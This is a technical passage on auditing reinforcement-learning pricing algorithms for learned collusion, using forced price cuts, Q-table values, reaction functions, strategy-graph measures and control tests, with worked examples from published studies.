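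The auditor should also force deviations of several sizes. With five demand levels, the average policy hardly responded to price changes at the upper end of the range and raised output only after larger price falls. A policy that punishes a large deviation could therefore fail to respond to a small one.

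## Forcing a price cut and tracing the response

After finding the prices at which two frozen policies settle, an auditor lowers one firm's price and observes how both policies respond. The resulting path of prices, compared with the path without the cut, is an impulse response. Calvano and colleagues ran this test on each of their 1,000 trained pairs, and the results became the main evidence that pricing algorithms learn to punish.

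### The procedure

1. Run both frozen policies until play repeats, and choose a state on the attractor as period 0.
2. In period 1, replace one firm's price with a lower one. The other firm's policy chooses its price as usual.
3. From period 2 onwards, let both policies choose. In period 2 they respond to the prices of period 1, including the forced one.
4. Record both prices in every period until play returns to the old attractor or settles in another.
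5. Calculate the deviating firm's profit in each period, subtract the profit it would have earned without the cut, and add up the discounted differences.
6. Repeat the test with other cuts, with the other firm as the deviator and, if prices cycle, from every point of the cycle.

The firms choose their prices at the same moment, so the rival cannot respond until period 2. The deviating firm therefore has one period in which it can undercut a rival that still charges the old price. Write dₜ for its profit in period t after the cut and bₜ for its profit in the same period of undisturbed play. The net gain from the cut is

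G = (d₁ − b₁) + δ(d₂ − b₂) + δ²(d₃ − b₃) + …

The first bracket is the immediate gain, and the remaining terms are the gains or losses that follow. If G is negative, the cut is unprofitable overall.

When a pair returns to a constant price, every later bracket is zero and the sum ends there. When it rejoins a cycle out of step, or settles in a different attractor, the differences continue forever. The auditor can add them up exactly, because a cycle of L periods with profits c₁, c₂, …, c_L is worth (c₁ + δc₂ + … + δ^(L−1)c_L) / (1 − δ^L) from its first period onwards. Stopping the count after 40 periods would leave out 13 percent of the total weight at a δ of 0.95, which can change the result if prices have not returned by then.

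### A worked example

In the standard market, 1.78 was the most common price among the 2020 runs that ended with both firms charging the same price. If a pair has settled at 1.78, the static best response on the 15-price grid is 1.62. Calvano and colleagues' appendix gives the average response to a cut from 1.78 to 1.62. In period 2 the rival lowers its price by 13 percent, to about 1.54, and the deviating firm lowers its own by a further 4 percent, to about 1.56. The profits can be calculated from the demand formula.

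| Period | Deviator's price | Rival's price | Deviator's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.78 | 1.78 | 0.323 | 0.323 |
| 1 | 1.62 (forced) | 1.78 | 0.355 | 0.236 |
| 2 | 1.56 | 1.54 | 0.248 | 0.259 |

The deviating firm gains 0.355 − 0.323 = 0.032 in period 1 by cutting its price. In period 2 it earns 0.075 less than it would have without the cut, a discounted loss of 0.95 × 0.075 = 0.071. The first period of punishment therefore costs the firm more than twice what it gained, so it would be worse off even if both prices returned to 1.78 in period 3.

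Prices take several more periods to recover. Calvano and colleagues report that this cut lowers the deviating firm's discounted profits by about 3 percent on average. Without the cut, those profits would be 0.323 / 0.05 = 6.46, so the net loss is about 0.19. The first period of punishment accounts for roughly a third of the total cost, and the slow recovery for the rest.

In period 2, the deviating firm's policy sets a price of 1.56. If the rival were going to charge 1.78 again, as it did in period 1, the most profitable price for the period would still be 1.62. But the rival cuts its price to 1.54. Against that price, 1.56 earns 0.248, close to the maximum of about 0.252, while a return to 1.78 would earn only 0.194. Calvano and colleagues conclude that the deviating algorithm at least anticipates the punishment. Training has given a low price the highest value in the Q-table for a state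 that usually comes just before the rival's price falls.

### What the 2020 experiments found

On average over all 1,000 runs, the rival responded to a cut to the static best response by sharply lowering its own price, and then both prices gradually returned to their old level. The rival's price stayed well above the Nash price throughout. Calvano and colleagues also forced every other possible cut. The next table shows part of their results for pairs at 1.78, with the profit during the cut recalculated from the demand formula.

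| Forced price | Deviator's profit during the cut | Deviator's price change in the next period | Share of cases in which the cut did not pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.43 | 0.319 | +9% | 99% |
| 1.51 | 0.344 | +3% | 98% |
| 1.58 | 0.355 | −2% | 96% |
| 1.62 | 0.355 | −4% | 97% |
| 1.66 | 0.352 | −5% | 98% |
| 1.74 | 0.336 | −11% | 98% |

The rival lowers its price by about 13 percent in each of these rows, so its response hardly depends on the size of the cut. The deviating firm raises its price after a deep cut and lowers it further after a shallow one, reaching a price between 1.55 and 1.58 in every row. A firm that cuts its price by one grid step, from 1.78 to 1.74, therefore faces nearly the same price war as one that cuts to the lowest price available.

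After a small cut, both prices fall below the level that the auditor forced. Calvano and colleagues call this overshooting and regard it as evidence of punishment, because a system drifting back to its resting point would not first move further away. The overshooting rules out a smooth, mechanical recovery, but a policy that looks up its price in a table of 225 states may not return smoothly. Prices could fall further before recovering even if the table contained no punishment. Forcing a price rise, one of the control tests described later, helps distinguish these explanations.

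A cut from 1.78 to 1.43 earns 0.319 in the period of the cut, less than the 0.323 the firm would have earned at 1.78. The cut would reduce profit even if the rival never responded, so the 99 percent in the last column of that row is weak evidence of punishment. An auditor should calculate what each cut would earn against a rival that kept its price fixed, and give weight only to the cuts that would raise profit in that case.

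Calvano and colleagues find that the deviation is unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases across starting prices and cuts. The lowest shares, 82 and 88 percent, come from starting prices of 1.62 and 1.97, which few runs reached. An earlier version of the table, which they presented at a Federal Trade Commission conference in 2019, gives similar results. For the cut to the static best response alone, the summary tables in the appendix give 93.6 percent. Those tables may include the runs that ended in cycles, where punishment could be less reliable.

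Most punishments end after 5 to 7 periods. At a starting price of 1.78, they last between 5.6 and 5.9 periods on average for every size of cut. The measure seems to count one period more than the recovery takes, since the appendix lists a length of 1 for a "cut" that leaves the price unchanged.

Calvano and colleagues also compared punishments across the 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration that they tried. Settings with harsher punishments tended to have higher profit gains, with a correlation of 76 percent, which they take as a further sign of genuine collusion. Part of this correlation may be arithmetic, because in their table of responses the rival's price usually falls to between 1.5 and 1.6, whether it started at 1.66 or at 1.93. A higher starting price therefore means both a larger percentage cut and a higher profit gain.

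### Markets in which the cut often pays

The same test gives weaker results in some other versions of the market. The table below uses figures from the appendix by Calvano and colleagues, who retrained the algorithms in each version and then forced one firm to charge its static best-response price.

| Market | Profit gain | Rival's average price cut | Cut unprofitable | Length of punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
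| Two firms, 15 prices | 0.85 | 12.7% | 93.6% | 5.7 periods |
| Two firms, 100 prices | 0.70 | 7.1% | 98.6% | 23.3 periods |
| Three firms | 0.64 | 7.8% | 88.2% | 11.7 periods |
| Four firms | 0.56 | 8.0% | 89.9% | 18.4 periods |
| Two firms, two periods of memory | 0.57 | 3.0% | 44.1% | 24.0 periods |
| A third firm enters and leaves at random | 0.58 | 0.6% | 43.2% | 9.6 periods |

In the first four markets, the punishment nearly always cancels the gain from the cut, although it can be mild and long instead of sharp and short. In the last two, the cut pays in more than half of the runs, yet the firms still earn well above the competitive level. An auditor who inferred punishment from high profits would therefore be wrong about many of these pairs. (In the last row, the third firm enters or leaves with a probability of 0.1 percent per period.)

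It is not obvious why a longer memory weakens the punishment so much. The Q-tables are much larger with two periods of memory, so the algorithms visit each state far less often. But the tables in the four-firm market are just as large, and punishment there makes the cut unprofitable in about nine runs out of ten.

### Choosing the size and length of the cut

The static best response is a natural first choice because it offers the largest immediate gain. Even if the rival's response makes that cut unprofitable, a smaller cut may still be profitable. Each forced price puts the policies in a different state, and a policy's entry for one state can't be inferred with certainty from its entry for another. In the 2020 results, every cut led to roughly the same response on average, but this may not hold for a single pair of policies. With 15 prices, there are at most 14 lower prices to try for each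 firm, so an auditor can test them all.

Most tests force the price for only one period. Calvano and colleagues also held one firm at the Nash price for five periods and found a broadly similar pattern of punishment and recovery. With a one-period memory, the policies cannot punish a cut more severely just because it lasted longer. When the auditor returns control after the fifth period, the next prices depend only on the prices in that period. If the rival's price had already stopped changing by then, a 50-period cut would lead to exactly the same recovery as a five-period cut.

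The longer test is still useful because it shows what the rival does while the undercutting continues. If the rival keeps its price low, persistent undercutting is expensive. But if it lowers its price for only one period and then raises it again, a firm could profit by undercutting it repeatedly, even though a single cut does not pay. Testing one fixed price for five periods catches only the simplest version of this problem, so a later section calculates the best possible deviation.

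### Choosing the firm and the moment

Two firms can have very different incentives to cut prices, even with identical products and costs. Suppose firm 1 has settled at a price of 1.70 and firm 2 at 1.82. Firm 1 earns 0.365 per period and firm 2 earns 0.264. Firm 1's best cut, to 1.62, would raise its profit for one period by only 0.007. Firm 2's best cut, to 1.58, would raise its profit by 0.057, about eight times as much. An auditor who forced only firm 1 to cut could find that a mild response deters it, and miss that the same response would not deter firm 2. More than a third of the 2020 runs ended with the two firms at different constant prices, so the auditor should test both.

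With three or more firms, the auditor also needs to record each rival's response separately. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) applies the test to simulated power generators that submit bids, and reports three scenarios. With low demand and large cost differences, the other generators lowered their bids after the forced deviation and then returned to their earlier ones. With low demand and medium cost differences, two generators responded strongly while another hardly changed its bids. An average over the rivals would have hidden that only some of them punished. With medium demand and large cost differences, the rivals showed no comparable response, and the deviating generator kept its gain.

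If prices cycle, a cut gains more in a period when the rival's price is high. Calvano and colleagues average the results over all points of a cycle and count the average as one observation, so that long cycles do not outweigh constant prices in their totals. This average is less useful for auditing a single pair, because it could show a loss even if a firm would profit from cutting at one point of the cycle.

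A cycle also complicates the choice of the forced price. Frick forces the static best response to the price that the rival last charged. When prices are constant, the rival charges that price again, so the forced price is the best response to it. In a cycle, the rival will usually charge a different price in the period of the cut. An auditor who holds both frozen policies can look up the rival's next price and calculate the best response to that instead.

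### The 2026 replication

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the test on a new set of policies. They trained 1,024 pairs in the standard market, in eight batches of 128 runs that differed only in their random seeds, and froze the resulting 2,048 policies before every test. They started each pair from ten random states, let it settle, and then forced one firm to charge its static best-response price for one period. They recorded prices from five periods before the cut to 40 periods after it.

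| Result | Pairs out of 1,024 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The rival's price fell | 1,013 | 98.9% |
| Both prices returned to the old attractor | 1,006 | 98.2% |
| They returned within five periods | 618 | 60.4% |
| The cut was unprofitable | 946 | 92.4% |

The rival's price fell by 0.303 on average, from a starting level of 1.775 to almost exactly the Nash level. This is a 17 percent drop, compared with 12.7 percent in the 2020 experiments. The different training schedule could explain the harsher response, or the two studies may measure the fall differently. Recovery took 4.7 periods on average, compared with 5.7 in the 2020 experiments, but this difference may only reflect how the earlier study counts periods.

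The cut raised the deviating firm's profit by an average of 0.035 in the period when the auditor forced it. The discounted losses that followed averaged 0.208, for a net loss of 0.173. For a pair at the average starting price, this is a little under 3 percent of total discounted profit, close to the losses that Calvano and colleagues found. The price path and the loss from a single cut therefore do not depend on one team's code or on exactly how the algorithms were trained.

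In the other 78 pairs, the price cut was profitable. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, the rival responded in these pairs too, but too mildly to cancel the immediate gain. A chart of prices alone could look like punishment in all 78, so the auditor has to calculate profits to distinguish them from the other 946.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso find the same price path but doubt that it shows a punishment mechanism. They point out that the same frozen policies also respond to price rises, and that deviations more elaborate than a single cut can be profitable.

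### Averages and individual runs

An average over many runs can show a pattern that few of them follow. If the rival's price fell sharply in half of the runs and not at all in the other half, the average would show a moderate punishment that no policy had learned. Calvano and colleagues therefore published the middle half and the full range of the responses in each period, for the runs that ended at constant prices. The responses varied considerably, especially in the first periods after the cut, but the general pattern was still a fall in price followed by a recovery.

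Frick also found that prices fell and then recovered in every run that had reached equilibrium play. The responses varied less across runs than those of Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning algorithms, but they still differed in severity. About 20 percent of the runs in which the tested deviation was profitable also showed punishment, but it was too weak to deter the deviation, and further training did not strengthen it.

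An average can be misleading about the recovery when firms take turns setting prices. Klein (2018), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, studies two firms that sell an identical product. They alternate in setting prices, one firm per period, so each price lasts two periods. The firm with the lower price serves the whole market, and the firms split it if their prices are equal. Total demand at price p is 1 − p, and production costs nothing. The seven possible prices run from 0 to 1 in steps of one sixth.

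The joint monopoly price in this market is 0.5, at which each firm earns 0.125 per period. A firm that cuts its price by one step, to one third, takes every customer and earns 1/3 × 2/3 = 0.222 until its rival's turn comes. Each policy depends only on the rival's current price, so it has seven entries. The rival responds to the cut with the price its policy lists for one third, the first firm responds to that price in the same way, and the sequence continues until prices are back at 0.5.

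After training 1,000 pairs of policies for 500,000 periods each, Klein found that 667 pairs had reached a Nash equilibrium, in which neither firm could earn more by changing only its own policy. Of these, 241 had settled at the joint monopoly price, and in each of them Klein forced one firm to cut its price. On average, prices spiralled down for a few periods before returning to the monopoly level, and the firm that cut its price made a net loss from doing so.

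The net loss is expected because Klein had selected pairs in which no deviation could be profitable. The forced cut adds evidence about the form of the response, showing that a temporary price war supports the high price. The test does not cover the other 759 pairs, including the 333 that had not reached a Nash equilibrium. Most of those 333 followed repeating cycles in which prices fell step by step and then jumped up.

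In each of Klein's runs, the price stayed low for a few periods and then jumped straight back to the monopoly level. The jumps came at different times in different runs, so the recovery looks gradual on Klein's chart of average prices. An auditor who expected an actual pair of policies to recover gradually could mistake the sudden jump for a sign that they were following some other strategy.

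## Reading punishment from the Q-table and the strategy graph

A forced price cut tests a policy in a few states at a time. The Q-table contains the algorithm's estimate of what a cut is worth and its response to every price the rival could charge. With both firms' tables, an auditor can trace the path from each of the 225 states to the long-run prices.

### The value of an undercut

In a fully trained table, each Q-value is the sum of two parts:

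Q(s, p) = π(s, p) + δ × V(s′)

Here π(s, p) is the profit from charging price p in the current period, s′ is the state that follows, and V(s′) is the highest Q-value in the row for s′. If the rival responds harshly to a price cut, V(s′) is low.

Suppose two firms have settled at 1.78 in the standard market. Each earns 0.323 per period, and earning that forever is worth 0.323 / 0.05 = 6.46. A cut to 1.62 earns 0.355 in the current period, so it is worth less than staying at 1.78 if

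0.355 + 0.95 × V(s′) < 6.46,

which means that V(s′) must be below about 6.43. A fall of 0.034, or half a percent, is enough to deter the cut. The required fall is always the immediate gain divided by δ. It is small because V(s′) covers all future periods, while the cut brings extra profit in only one.

| Price after the cut | Profit in the period | The cut does not pay if V(s′) is below | Required fall from 6.46 |
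|---|---|---|---|
| 1.74 | 0.336 | 6.446 | 0.014 |
| 1.66 | 0.352 | 6.429 | 0.031 |
| 1.62 | 0.355 | 6.426 | 0.034 |
| 1.51 | 0.344 | 6.438 | 0.022 |
| 1.43 | 0.319 | 6.464 | None |

The punishments in the 2020 experiments were much harsher than deterrence requires. The average loss of about 3 percent from the cut to 1.62 implies a V(s′) of about 6.22. This is a fall of 0.24, about seven times what is needed to deter the cut.

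The auditor can find V(s′) by looking up the highest entry in the row for s′, or by subtracting the period's profit from the Q-value of the cut and dividing by δ. The results may differ because the algorithm updates only one cell at a time. If the Q-value of the cut is 6.20, the implied V(s′) is (6.20 − 0.355) / 0.95 = 6.15. If the row for s′ now has a maximum of 6.44, the algorithm last tried the cut when its estimate of V(s′) was lower. The current estimates imply that the cut would be worthwhile, but the policy still avoids it.

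Even when the two figures agree, both may be wrong. The auditor can check them by running the frozen policies from s′ and adding up the discounted profits. If this total is above 6.43 but the table's estimate is below 6.43, that mistaken estimate is keeping the price high.

### Entries that training has barely touched

An error of half a percent can come from the Q-table's initial values, which assume a rival that prices at random. In the standard market, the initial value is about 6.24 for a price of 1.62, while the highest initial value in every row is about 6.28, for a price of 1.58.

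Both numbers are below 6.43. If the algorithm tries the cut from 1.78 to 1.62 and reaches a row it has never updated, it values the cut at 0.355 + 0.95 × 6.28 = 6.32, below 6.46. The table then appears to contain a penalty for cutting, although no rival has ever imposed one.

Researchers disagree about how much these starting values matter. Calvano and colleagues calculate that random exploration alone updates each entry about 20 times, after which the starting value makes up only 3 percent of the entry. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue that visits concentrate around the long-run path as exploration fades, so entries elsewhere keep their starting values or reflect only a few samples.

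The figure of 3 percent understates the problem because it counts only the weight of a cell's own starting value. Each update also uses the row for the next state, whose cells had starting values too. And because most random visits come early in training, a cell may retain almost none of its starting value and still reflect play against a rival that was pricing largely at random.

Under the 2020 method, the starting value depends only on the firm's own price, so all 225 entries in a column start equal. An entry that still has exactly its starting value has almost certainly never changed. For the other entries, the auditor needs a count of visits to each one, or copies of the table from several points in training.

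Other starting values can create larger errors. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (Werner, 2025) fills the Q-table with random numbers between 0 and 1. In the paper's two-firm market, sharing sales at the monopoly price forever is worth 2,400, so a price the algorithm had never tried would look almost worthless.

### Policies that lower their own price after a cut

V(s′) can also be low because of what the deviating firm does next. In *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, Courthoud (2021) trained pairs of Q-learning algorithms that could observe only their own last price. With five possible prices, each table had 5 × 5 = 25 cells. Neither algorithm could respond to its rival, yet average prices and profits over 100 runs ended up closer to the monopoly level than to the Nash level.

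Courthoud then forced one algorithm to cut its price. The rival kept charging its old price because it could not observe the cut. The deviating algorithm lowered its price further over the next few periods before returning to the old level. It gained in the period of the cut and lost afterwards, so its profits followed the same pattern as if the rival had punished it.

Courthoud explains how an algorithm can learn such a response. Late in training, random choices are rare, so a random cut usually lasts only one period. The algorithm's policy then sets a low price for the next period, and the algorithm attributes the poor profits to the cut. To find a better price for the period after a cut, it would have to make two random choices in a row. If the chance of a random choice is 1 percent, this happens about once in 10,000 periods.

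Courthoud argues that this behaviour meets Harrington's definition of collusion, because the strategy contains both a reward and a punishment. The case for calling it deterrence is weak, because the rival never retaliates and the firm could undercut it indefinitely. When Courthoud retrained one algorithm against its unchanged rival, the retrained algorithm learned to earn more. The experiment still shows that preventing algorithms from observing rivals' prices, a rule that Harrington considered for simple markets of this kind, would not be enough to keep prices competitive.

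To find out why V(s′) is low, the auditor can recalculate the deviating firm's profits with the rival's price held at its old level. In the average response to a cut from 1.78 to 1.62, the deviating firm charges 1.56 in the next period and earns 0.248, because the rival has dropped to 1.54. If the rival had stayed at 1.78, a price of 1.56 would have earned 0.353, more than the 0.323 from not cutting. The rival's response therefore accounts for the whole loss in that period. In Courthoud's pairs, the same calculation would leave the loss unchanged.

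### The reaction function

A firm's table contains its response to a rival's price cut. The auditor fixes the firm's own last price at its long-run level and lists the price the firm charges after each possible price by its rival. This list, the reaction function, takes up 15 of the table's 225 entries and gives the firm's first reply to any cut. By the next period the firm's own price has changed, so its later replies are elsewhere in the table.

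The table below compares four reaction functions for a firm that has settled at a price of 1.78. Under the trigger rule, the firm charges 1.47 after the rival departs from 1.78 in either direction, while under the threshold rule it does so only if the rival charged less than 1.78. The last column uses the average replies that Calvano and colleagues report for price cuts.

| Rival's last price | Static best response | Trigger rule | Threshold rule | Average in 2020 |
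|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.43 | 1.47 | 1.47 | 1.47 | 1.54 |
| 1.58 | 1.51 | 1.47 | 1.47 | 1.54 |
| 1.66 | 1.54 | 1.47 | 1.47 | 1.54 |
| 1.74 | 1.58 | 1.47 | 1.47 | 1.54 |
| 1.78 | 1.62 | 1.78 | 1.78 | 1.78 |
| 1.93 | 1.66 | 1.47 | 1.78 | – |

The average reply is flat below 1.78 and jumps at 1.78, as it would under either punishment rule. Few individual policies are this regular. Calvano and colleagues write that the severity of the response varies "rather capriciously" with the distance from the long-run prices. Even when they averaged only over runs that settled at the same prices, they found no recognisable pattern apart from the jump.

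Lopes de Moraes and De Losso compared the reaction function of each of their 2,048 policies with the static best response. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two always rise together and −1 if one always falls as the other rises. The correlation averaged 0.18 and ranged from −0.70 to 0.84 across policies. In charts of the full policies, high and low prices were scattered over the whole table, whereas the researchers' handwritten punishment rules formed clean bands. They conclude that the learned policies lack the best-response logic needed for a threat.

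The low correlation is poor evidence against punishment, because a policy that punishes every price cut can have an equally low correlation. The trigger rule in the table and the threshold rule both punish every price cut and differ only in how they respond to price increases. However, the trigger rule's rank correlation with the static best response is between 0.12 and 0.19, depending on whether the best responses are rounded to the price grid, while the threshold rule's is about 0.85.

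The correlations range widely, which shows that the algorithms did not learn one common rule, so an auditor has to read each policy separately. If the firm has settled at 1.78, its rival has nine lower prices to choose from, and the auditor can check whether the firm replies to each with a price below 1.78. A table filled at random would pass this check about 1 percent of the time.

### Strategies in smaller games

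When firms have fewer prices to choose from, researchers can often recognise a learned policy as a known strategy. In Werner's market, two or three firms sell an identical product to 60 buyers, each of whom will pay up to 4 for one unit. Production costs nothing, and the firms choose whole-number prices from 0 to 5. The firm with the lowest price serves all the buyers, and firms that tie for the lowest price share them equally. The monopoly price is 4, and the competitive benchmark is 1.

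Werner trained 1,000 groups of algorithms under each of 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration, for both market sizes. The policy Werner selected as the best charges 4 if every firm charged 4 in the last period or every firm charged 1, and otherwise charges 1. Game theorists call this kind of rule "win-stay lose-shift".

When two firms follow the rule, each earns 120 per period at a price of 4. A firm that cuts its price to 3 earns 180. In the next period, both firms charge 1 and earn 30, and then they return to 4. The firm that cut its price gains 60 at first but loses 90 in the next period, which is worth 0.95 × 90 = 85.5 after discounting, so the cut is unprofitable.

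The same rule would fail to deter a price cut in a market with three firms. Each earns 80 at the monopoly price, the undercutting firm still earns 180, and the punishment leaves each with 20. The undercutting firm gains 100 and loses only 0.95 × 60 = 57. An auditor who recognises a known strategy still has to check whether its punishment is severe enough for the market.

The next table gives the share of runs in which the algorithms learned each type of strategy.

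| Strategy | Two firms, all settings | Two firms, 100 best runs | Three firms, all settings | Three firms, 100 best runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win-stay lose-shift | 34% | 100% | 4% | 37% |
| Other one-period punishment | 19% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Longer punishment | 31% | 0% | 24% | 53% |
| Always the competitive price | 0% | 0% | 53% | 0% |
| Grim trigger | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The figures for the 100 best runs partly reflect how Werner chose them. The criterion multiplies a policy's average value over all states by the share of states in which it is the best reply to its rivals. This favours policies that return to high prices from any state, which counts against a grim trigger. But no grim trigger appeared in the much larger set of all runs either. Among the best runs in the three-firm market, 81 percent of the longer punishments followed a price path that occurred only once.

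Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) reduced the problem further in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, to a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player either cooperates or defects. With one round of memory, there are only four states. If one player defects and the other cooperates, the defector earns 50 and the cooperator earns 12. Each player earns 25 if both defect, and 32, 40 or 48 if both cooperate. The algorithms often learned win-stay lose-shift or tit-for-tat, which copies the rival's last move.

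They also learned a previously undocumented rule, which cooperates only if both players defected in the last round. Kasberger and colleagues call it "win-shift lose-shift". When both players follow it, they alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The rule does not deter defection. Suppose each player earns 48 from mutual cooperation, and one player defects in a round when both were due to cooperate. That player earns 50 instead, both defect in the next round, and then both cooperate, as they would have done anyway. An auditor who saw only the defection and the return to cooperation could mistake this for punishment, but the four table entries show that the rule also defects after mutual cooperation.

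Whether algorithms keep the same partner throughout training also affects which strategies they learn. Pairs that always trained together almost never learned a grim trigger. When Kasberger and colleagues instead rematched algorithms within larger groups during training, win-shift lose-shift disappeared and the grim trigger became common. Other studies may therefore have found no grim triggers because they trained each pair in isolation.

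### Drawing the strategy graph

A reaction function covers only the first reply. To follow the whole response, the auditor draws a strategy graph, with one node for each state and an arrow to the state that follows when both frozen policies act. Eschenbaum and Meylahn use a version of the standard market with three prices: the Nash price L, the monopoly price H, and the midpoint M. There are nine states, and the graph of one fully collusive pair looks like this:

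```
(L,M)  (L,H)  (M,L)  (M,M)  (M,H)  (H,L)  (H,M)
                       |
                       v
                     (L,L)
                       |
                       v
                     (H,H)  -> stays at (H,H)
```

All seven states in the top row lead to (L, L), where both firms earn the Nash profit for one period before returning to (H, H). This is win-stay lose-shift again. In the graph of a purely competitive pair, all nine states, including (L, L) itself, lead straight to (L, L).

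Eschenbaum and Meylahn looked for numbers that separate the two kinds of graph without using any prices. Three of them performed best:

- Maximum betweenness. For each state outside the attractor, count the states whose route to the attractor passes through it, including the state itself. The maximum betweenness is the highest count.
- Attractor in-degree. This is the number of arrows that lead into the attractor, including the attractor's arrow to itself. If the attractor is a cycle, the count is an average over its states.
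- Average path length. This is the average number of steps from a state to the attractor, counting zero for the attractor's own states.

| Measure | Competitive pair | Collusive pair |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum betweenness | 1 | 8 |
| Attractor in-degree | 9 | 2 |
| Average path length | 8/9 = 0.89 | 15/9 = 1.67 |

If a graph has several attractors, the measures use the one with the largest basin, and they ignore states outside that basin.

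### How well the measures track profits

The three-price market has 101 Nash equilibria across the different discount factors. Play in the largest basin ends at the Nash price in 28 of them, at the middle price in 48 (with a profit gain of 0.70), and at the monopoly price in 25. Across these three groups, in that order, the average maximum betweenness rises from 1.00 to 5.33 to 7.52, while the average in-degree falls from 6.75 to 4.33 to 2.48.

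Eschenbaum and Meylahn then calculated the measures for 1,800 pairs of Q-learning policies trained on a 15-price grid. They varied the discount factor from 0.1 to 0.95 to obtain both competitive and collusive pairs. The table gives each measure's correlation with the profit gain.

| Measure | 101 equilibria | All 1,800 trained pairs | The 500 pairs with δ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum betweenness | +0.94 | +0.67 | +0.73 |
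| Attractor in-degree | −0.83 | −0.67 | −0.56 |
| Average path length | +0.87 | +0.57 | +0.24 |
| Share of states in the largest basin | +0.83 | +0.14 | +0.41 |
| Number of attractors | −0.75 | −0.13 | −0.51 |

The last column is the most relevant to an audit because its 500 pairs all trained with the same discount factor. In the pooled sample the discount factor varies, and a low one can change both the profit gain and the shape of the graph. Within the 500 pairs, maximum betweenness still accounts for about half of the variation in profit gain. Among those with a profit gain above 0.8, the median maximum betweenness was 223 out of a possible 224, so in a typical pair a single state lay on the route from nearly every other state to the attractor.

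The measures also worked for a second learning algorithm, Decentralized Q-learning. In 600 runs with five prices, the correlations were +0.66 for maximum betweenness, −0.41 for in-degree and +0.55 for path length.

Betweenness and in-degree are not independent evidence. If the long-run price is constant and only one other state leads into the attractor, every route to the attractor must pass through that state, so that state has the highest possible betweenness.

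The state with the highest betweenness may also not be a punishment. Every route that passes through a given state also passes through the next one, so the count can only grow on the way to the attractor and is always highest at a state one step before it. In the three-price graph, that state is (L, L), because the punishment lasts one period. When prices recover gradually, it may be the last step of the recovery, with prices only slightly below their long-run level. To find the punishment, the auditor has to look up the prices along the whole route.

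### Cases the measures miss

Eschenbaum and Meylahn propose the measures as a first screen for deciding which policies to study more closely. They offer no cutoff above which a graph counts as collusive, and they note that a bottleneck may come from an operational constraint or from arbitrary entries for states the algorithm rarely visited. Bottlenecks formed during training can also remain when a policy faces an unfamiliar rival and prices are competitive.

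The measures also ignore prices. If two policies charge the monopoly price H whatever happened before, all nine states lead directly to (H, H), and neither firm punishes a price cut. Without price labels, the graph is identical to that of the competitive pair, so the measures give the same values for the monopoly price as for the Nash price.

A grim trigger also looks competitive. In the three-price market, its largest basin consists of the eight states that lead to (L, L), with a maximum betweenness of 1, an in-degree of 8 and an average path length of 0.88. Eschenbaum and Meylahn tried measuring around the highest-priced attractor instead, but the correlation between maximum betweenness and profit gain on the 101 equilibria then fell from +0.94 to +0.02. No other state leads to an isolated high-price state, so there is no bottleneck to find. A forced cut from that state would identify the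 grim trigger at once, because prices would fall and never recover.

An auditor who builds the graph by querying the policies already knows the prices in every state and has little reason to discard them. According to Eschenbaum and Meylahn, a 2026 preprint by Zhou classifies attractors by price level and basin size, and studies interventions that remove the high-priced ones. *Policy-Graph Audit Method for Algorithmic Collusion Detection in Multi-Agent Pricing Systems*, an anonymous technical disclosure from July 2026, outlines a similar method. It scores each attractor by where its average price falls between the Nash and monopoly levels, then combines the scores above a threshold into a single risk figure, weighting each score by basin size.

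Weighting by basin size could hide a grim trigger too. Suppose the threshold is 0.2 and the risk figure is the excess over it multiplied by the basin's share of the states. An attractor with a price index of 0.7 that draws in all 225 states contributes 0.5. A grim-trigger pair at the monopoly price has an excess of 0.8, but its basin is one state out of 225, so it contributes less than 0.004. If market prices are at the grim-trigger pair, the auditor should report its score without weighting.

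### Two readings of a single basin

In most trained pairs, every state leads to the same long-run prices. In 98 percent of the runs by Calvano and colleagues, fewer than three of the 225 states led anywhere else. In the graph of one pair that they published as an example, the routes to the long-run prices were 6 steps long on average and 18 at most, and a few states lay on many of the routes. From almost every state, both prices first moved towards the low end of the price grid and then climbed. Calvano and colleagues conclude that the algorithms resume cooperation after a punishment, whether one firm or both departed from the long-run price.

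Lopes de Moraes and De Losso draw the opposite conclusion from the 914 of their 1,024 pairs that have a single basin. They argue that because prices in such a pair reach the same long-run pattern from any starting point, their return after a cut cannot show that the policies detect and punish a departure.

They are right about the return, and Eschenbaum and Meylahn's results support them. Eschenbaum and Meylahn expected a large basin to be a sign of collusion, since a collusive strategy has to restore high prices from as many states as possible. But competitive pairs trained with low discount factors also tended to have a single basin, and the correlation between basin share and profit gain was only 0.14 across all 1,800 pairs.

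With a single attractor, the path after a price cut can still differ from the path after a price rise, although both must end at that attractor. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso therefore go too far when they argue that the two paths cannot differ. Suppose two firms in the three-price market have settled at (M, M). If one firm raises its price to H, the policies return directly to (M, M). From every other state they go to (L, L) first and then to (M, M). All nine states belong to one basin, yet only the price cut leads to a period of low prices. A firm that cuts its price from M to L gains 0.006 in that period and loses 0.081 in the next, so the punishment deters the cut.

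## Control tests: is the response a punishment?

After a forced cut, the auditor usually finds that the rival's price falls, the deviating firm loses more than it gained from the cut, and prices return to their old level. All of this can happen without a learned punishment. A firm that maximises only its current profit also lowers its price when a rival cuts its own. Most trained pairs of policies have a single attractor, so they return to it after any disturbance. A firm that leaves a high-price attractor will often lose money because prices are lower almost everywhere else. Control tests check for these alternative explanations by changing the deviation, the policies or the training.

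### Subtracting the ordinary reaction to a cheaper rival

In the standard market, a firm's static best response falls when its rival's price falls. If the rival cuts from 1.78 to 1.62, the best response drops from about 1.61 to about 1.54, or by roughly 0.43 for each unit of the cut. Only a larger fall is evidence of something more than short-run profit maximisation.

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, use the best response to a price cut as a baseline. They calculate that a firm that only best-responds lowers its price by 0.29 to 0.44 times the size of the cut, depending on the prices and the cut. The Q-learning policies they tested in the same market lowered their price by 1.30 times the size of the cut, and the cut lost money. Ordinary best responses would therefore explain between a fifth and a third of the reaction.

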